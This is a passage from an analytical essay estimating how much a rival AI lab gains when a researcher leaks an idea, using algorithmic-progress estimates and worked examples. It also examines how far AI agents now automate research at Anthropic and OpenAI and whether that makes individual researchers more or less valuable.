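Nobody knows *g* with any precision. The standard estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is about 3 for 2012 to 2023, counting only pretraining. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about 4, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Mertens and colleagues found that the industry as a whole improved by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, which is a factor of about 3.5 a year.

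Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability. Epoch AI lists the paper's main estimate as 6, with results between 2 and 50 for different families of models. The newsletter's author thinks 10 is the best guess once all training is counted, but gives a range of 2 to 50.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. The study estimates how quickly the computing needed to match an existing level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. The median estimate was 16× per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60×. A critic commenting on the full post noted that the detailed results ranged from about 1.2× to more than 19,000×, and took this as a sign that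 the method is unreliable, but agreed that 3× per year was too low for this kind of progress.

All these estimates could be too high or too low. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* explains that the usual calculation underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress if the labs with the best methods also use the most computing, and overestimates it if labs with less computing have better methods.

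The table applies the formula to four of the estimates.

| *g* | Source | Idea saves a tenth of the computing | Saves a third | Saves half | Saves nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.2 months | 4.4 months | 7.6 months | 25.2 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 10.0 |

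An idea can be worth a lot of money and still save little time. A method that cut the cost of a $1 billion training run by a tenth would be one of Amodei's "$100 million secrets", but by this measure it would put a rival ahead by only two to five weeks.

The higher values of *g* probably suit a rival that is behind. MIRI measured how fast developers catch up with a level somebody else has already reached, and followers can copy published methods and learn from the leader's products. A lab at the frontier has nobody to copy, so a lower value suits it better and a secret is worth more to it.

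### What a rival would actually gain

The formula is for a rival that gets the whole idea and can use it immediately. But only a share *f* of the gain may transfer, because the researcher forgets details or her new employer uses different software. The rival also needs *d* months to apply the idea, and would have found it without her after *r* months. Its gain from hiring her is therefore *f* × *T* from month *d* to month *r*, or zero if *d* is longer than *r*.

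Here is one case. Every input is an assumption.

| Input | Assumed value | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| *m*, gain in efficiency | 2 | About as much as the best small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested |
| *g*, yearly progress | 6 | Between the low and high estimates |
| *f*, share that transfers | 0.5 | She remembers the idea but not all the settings |
| *d*, time to apply it | 3 months | The rival has to rewrite the method and test it |
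| *r*, time until the rival finds it anyway | 6 months | Somewhat longer than DeepSeek needed after OpenAI previewed o1 |

The idea is worth 4.6 months of progress, and half of that benefit transfers, so the rival gains 2.3 months. The rival keeps this advantage for three months, after which it would have had the idea anyway.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones between January and May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The best open models came mostly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, so this gap is a reasonable proxy for the one between American labs and their Chinese rivals. In the worked case, a four-month gap would temporarily shrink to 1.7 months.

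That comparison overstates the secret's value, because the four-month gap reflects overall progress, which comes from more computing as well as better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Together with a *g* of 6, this makes overall progress about 25-fold a year, so an idea with an *m* of 2 is worth 2.6 months. Half of that is 1.3 months, or a third of the gap. To close the whole gap, the recruit would have to bring all of an idea that almost tripled the rival's efficiency.

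The real gap may also be wider than four months. Epoch AI used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring a higher score raised the estimate to six months. Closed labs also sometimes hold back their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* found the gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. More recent results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

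The gap between the leading closed labs may be smaller. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within 0.2 points of one another on a scale where the frontier rose by 0.55 points a year. That puts a little over four months of progress between the first and the tenth. A researcher who moved between two of these labs with an idea worth 2.6 months could change which of them was ahead.

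A lab several months behind the leader can evidently come close to matching it with far less computing, even with no known leak. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier. Moonshot used perhaps an eleventh as much computing as OpenAI, though Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

### How soon would the rival find it anyway?

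The best evidence on *r* comes from reasoning models, which were an unusually large advance. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that an ordinary model such as GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10 times as much computing to match OpenAI's o1 on tests of science and mathematics. With *m* at 10 and *g* at 6, the idea was worth more than 15 months.

But OpenAI's rivals matched o1 much sooner than that. Dataku's *DeepSeek R1 broke every reasoning benchmark* counts 130 days between the preview of o1 in September 2024 and the release of R1. Its author had expected open models to need 12 to 18 months. Moonshot released a reasoning model on the same day as R1, according to Pandaily's *Follow-Up On OpenAI, China’s o1-Class Reasoning Models Are Being Introduced*. Pandaily's *Kimi k1.5* reported that this model matched the full version of o1, though the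 scores came from Moonshot itself.

Two companies reached this point at the same time, which makes a single well-placed leak a less likely explanation. Both had shown earlier reasoning models in November 2024, so they were probably working on the problem before o1 appeared or soon after. A researcher who left OpenAI for DeepSeek on the day o1 was previewed, and needed three months to get the method working, would have saved DeepSeek little more than a month.

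An earlier departure could have mattered far more, because *r* is counted from the leak rather than the product release. Press reports trace OpenAI's work on the idea back to 2023. If a researcher had taken it to a rival in August of that year, 17 months before R1 came out, a rival that needed three months to prepare would have had 14 months' use of the idea. This assumes the rival already had a model good enough to benefit. Reasoning training may achieve little with a weak model, and DeepSeek finished the model it built R1 on only in December 2024. For many rivals, *d* would have been closer to a year.

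The 130-day figure also depends on what counts as a match. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models did not become good enough for much of the coding that made Anthropic rich until the summer of 2026. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but a model can match another on tests and still be much less useful. If we judge a match by usefulness, *r* was well over a year.

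### What rivals learn without hiring anyone

DeepSeek published a paper describing how it trained R1, and its licence let others train new models on R1's answers, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. Companies across the industry began trying to reproduce the model. Meta reportedly set up special teams to study it, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models*. From January 2025, a competitor could learn the basic method for training a reasoning model from DeepSeek's paper, without getting it from a researcher. An OpenAI researcher could still offer the refinements that OpenAI had made since.

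Distillation can copy abilities that no paper explains. In an early example, a small model called DistilBERT learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of the computing, according to Epoch AI. In the formula, that is an *m* of more than 30. Epoch AI thinks distillation may partly explain how DeepSeek got close to o1 in a few months, although OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users.

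But distillation can't take a rival past the model it is copying. It helps a follower stay close behind by making existing abilities cheaper to reproduce. A researcher's knowledge of an unreleased method could put her new employer in front. Papers and distillation therefore make what she knows about models already on sale less valuable, while her knowledge of the next model keeps most of its value.

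### Why a few months matter for safety

A lab that is ahead can delay a release to test a model more thoroughly or fix a problem, and still be first. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for such delays. He suggests that a lab might want an extra six months for research on controlling a very capable system. He expects a lead of one or two months to mean a race with no room for safety.

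By the estimates above, no lab is close to two years ahead. A lab that is four months ahead and spends six months on safety work will fall behind unless its rivals slow down too. If a leak cuts that lead by 1.3 months, to 2.7, the lab might release the model without repeating a worrying test it would otherwise have rerun.

Fear of a leak can have the same effect when nothing has leaked. Suppose a lab is four months ahead and thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival has learned a secret worth two months. Its expected lead is 3.4 months. But its managers can't find out whether the leak happened, and if they badly want to be first, they will plan for a lead of only two months. They then give up two months of testing, even though there is a 70% chance that they had the time. If the rival has similar fears about its own secrets, both labs rush.

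Good security can therefore make a lab more cautious even if no spy tries to get in, because managers who trust it don't have to assume the worst. But it also slows research, which reduces the lab's lead. Aschenbrenner considers a 10% slowdown acceptable, since keeping 90% of the speed is better than losing every advance to a competitor. A 10% slowdown sets a lab back about 1.2 months a year, nearly as much as the 1.3 months lost in the worked case. For that lab, the security would make up for the slowdown only if it prevented about one such leak every year. If the secret were as important as the idea behind o1 and leaked a year before release, preventing that one leak could justify many years of slower research.

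A longer lead doesn't make a lab careful, though. The lab can spend the extra months on safety tests or on training an even more powerful model before anyone else can.

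## Do individual researchers matter less once AI does the research?

The estimates of what a rival gains from a researcher assume that people do the research. Frontier labs now give a growing share of it to agents, AI systems that can write code, run it and work on a task for hours. If agents could do all of it, a lab would lose little when a researcher resigned, and a rival would want the agents instead of the person. No lab says its agents can do that yet, but the labs' own figures for how much agents do rose quickly in 2026.

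### How much of the research does AI do?

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025. The figure presumably measures volume, so a thousand-line internal dashboard would count for more than a few lines that make training cheaper.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If that is comparable with the 45-fold figure the company gave investors for the third quarter, the amount of code rose more than fivefold in three months, and research surely didn't speed up that much. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

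Anthropic's staff gave a lower estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that accurate answers are hard to get from such surveys. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

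In September Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" the work at this level. By August, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

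"Leads" is a generous word when a person still supplies the goal. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. A quarter of the work may also account for much more or less than a quarter of the progress. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators will work inside the company and monitor such figures.

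On 6 September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure includes any time agents spend on useless experiments. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

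OpenAI's agents also needed help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning, although a short plan can determine months of work.

Anthropic says in its S-1 that it intends to go much further. According to thezvi, its core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would build their own successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors about losing key staff, much of whose work it would have to automate to carry out this plan.

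Nearly all these figures come from the labs. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that there is too little evidence to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### An outside test of whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors and web access.

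The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised most of the study's coauthors, since nine of the 11 who had made a prediction expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly failed at judgement. They started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but listed the worst ones alongside trivial ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

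Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own ways to answer the questions. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5.

Agents do much better when they have a score to raise. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

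A researcher who can turn a vague aim into a good measure is therefore still hard to replace. Outsiders don't know how often frontier labs need this skill, because they don't know how much progress comes from open-ended research and how much from improving results on known measures.

### Why a resignation might cost less

Some of the know-how that labs used to lose when people left is becoming easier to replace, such as an experienced engineer's knowledge of where to look first when a training run fails. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and it found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken a person two or three days.

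Researchers also depend less on knowing which colleague to ask. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said that people who once asked each other for small favours now ask Claude. If colleagues work together less, they build up less team-specific capital, so the lab has less of it to lose.

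Anthropic also argues that great ideas matter less than people think, because ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says agents do this work well. This is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that just two ideas accounted for most of the gains they could reconstruct. Using those two ideas took a great deal of ordinary work, but a lab could still lose a lot if it lost the person behind the next such idea.

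Agents may acquire research taste too. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' recorded sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This suggests that newer models choose better than older ones. It doesn't show that they have better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human could have done better.

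A researcher who has worked through AI agents for a year also leaves behind her instructions and corrections, which her successor can use. If she joins a rival with weaker agents, she may get much less done there, as the star analysts did when they moved to weaker banks.

### Why a few people might matter more

Choosing what to do takes up more of a project as the rest gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, ten for deciding what to do and 90 for doing it. If agents do the second part ten times as fast, it takes nine hours, and deciding takes up more than half of the 19-hour total. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't finish the project in less than ten hours. If deciding takes a share *a* of the original time, and agents do the rest *s* times as fast, its new share is

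*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)/*s*).

OpenAI expects something like this, since it writes that the tasks that are hardest to automate will become important bottlenecks.

A researcher who chooses experiments well will also have far more labour to direct. Suppose a lab has 500 researchers who each run 20 experiments a year, and AI agents then let 50 people direct the same 10,000 experiments, 200 each. If 10% of an ordinary researcher's experiments succeed and 15% of the best researcher's do, her advantage grows from one extra success a year to ten, even though her judgement hasn't improved. If she leaves, the lab also has only 49 other people who do her kind of work, instead of 499.

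Some researchers already seem to direct much more AI labour than others. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of model time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. But heavy use doesn't necessarily mean good judgement, and some of the difference may come from the kind of work people do.

Anthropic's *Economic Research* found a smaller difference between users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Users mostly decided what to do, and Claude mostly decided how. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. If the same were true at the frontier, better taste would multiply a researcher's output by less than the invented example suggests. However, most coding tasks have a clear goal, so they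 are a poor test of the skill that matters most in research.

AI agents could also replace taste if a lab had enough chips to run large experiments on every proposal, because almost anyone could then pick the winners from the results. But if a lab can write the code for twenty proposals and has only enough chips to test two, it needs good taste as much as before. OpenAI says that computing power already limits its progress and may limit it more as other bottlenecks shrink.

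Both arguments could therefore be right, but about different people. A lab might hardly notice the loss of an engineer whose main skill was debugging, but suffer more than it would today from losing one of the few people who decide what runs on its largest cluster. It might also struggle to train successors to those few, because junior researchers learn judgement partly by running the experiments that agents now run.

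### What a rival could take instead of the person

When researchers work with AI agents, they leave a record of judgements that nobody used to write down. Suppose an agent proposes to test a data filter on a small model. The researcher replies that the filter will look good there but fail on a large model, and tells the agent to start with a bigger one. Later she rejects a result because the errors are falling too smoothly. She might never have thought of either point if an interviewer had asked her to explain her methods, but she responds to each case as it comes up. The software saves her reply along with the work that prompted it and what happened next.

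A rival used to need months of work beside a researcher to learn her research taste. If it stole thousands of her logged exchanges with an AI, it could instead try to train its own model on them, without hiring her or even knowing her name. An engineer who maintained the logs could copy them for the rival without understanding why they were valuable.

A thief would have trouble finding the useful exchanges. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. One of the company's monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, Mint reports, so the full record must be much larger. Most of it is probably routine. A thief would have to know which researchers' sessions to take, or copy so much that the lab would have a good chance of noticing.

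A log of a researcher's corrections is a confidential file that belongs to the lab, so the law protects it better than it protects the researcher's taste.

The logs would record the researcher's objections, but not her reasons for letting other proposals pass or what she discussed with a colleague over lunch. Some of her corrections would be wrong, and others would apply only to her lab's software.

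If the lab trained its own research model on the logs, some of her judgement would end up in that model's weights. A rival that stole the weights would then gain more of the skill needed to build the next model, which rivals have mostly had to get from people until now. If the lab sold access to the model, rivals might also get some of that judgement through distillation.

### Have companies captured expertise this way?

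In the 1980s Aldo Cimino, a specialist in the machines that sterilise Campbell Soup's cans, was about to retire. Engineers interviewed him for months and turned his answers into a program with about 150 rules, which helped factory staff diagnose common faults. This worked for knowledge that Cimino could put into words.

Newer methods don't need experts to explain what they know. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank a language model's answers, without having to say what made one answer better than another. Trained on these examples and rankings, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

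The best workplace evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 support workers at a company that gave them an AI assistant trained partly on records of its workers' conversations with customers. The number of problems they solved per hour rose by 14% on average and by 34% among new and less skilled workers. The most experienced workers gained almost nothing. The economists think the assistant learned the best workers' habits and passed them on to the others. But a support conversation takes minutes, and the company soon knows whether it went well. A lab may need months to find out whether a researcher's decision was right, so it would have far fewer clear examples to train an AI on.

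AI companies now pay for expertise directly. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models for training its AI. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, which supplies training data, were asking contractors to upload real work from their past and current jobs. The contractors were supposed to remove confidential material first, but anyone who misjudged what was confidential could give away an employer's secrets. OpenAI is not known to have published how much either project improved its AI models.

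Nobody has publicly shown that training on a frontier researcher's corrections gives a model better research taste. Anthropic does keep session records suitable for such training, since it built its test of next steps from them. It describes using these records to compare models, but not to train them.

### What would show which case is right?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how labs divide their research spending between people and capital such as computing, and how researchers spend their time. These figures would show how far automation has gone, but more money would go to computing in both cases. The table lists observations that would distinguish the two cases.

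| Observation | If individuals matter less | If a few people matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after a research leader resigns | Shrinks as agents do more of the work | Grows |
| Results when different researchers direct the same agents with the same chips | Become more alike as agents improve | Move further apart |
| Pay | Falls even for the best-known researchers | Rises for a few and falls for most others |
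| Repeats of Kirgis and colleagues' test with better models | Authors accept papers that nobody steered | Authors accept papers only when a skilled researcher steered the agents |

Departures and pay are weak evidence of whether individual researchers matter less, because other changes, such as bigger computing budgets, can hide or mimic the effects in the table. Comparing researchers who direct the same agents would be a much cleaner test. A lab could run it in a few weeks by giving ten people the same problem and computing budget, then repeat it with each new model.

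Outsiders might never see the results. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive access from Anthropic. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".
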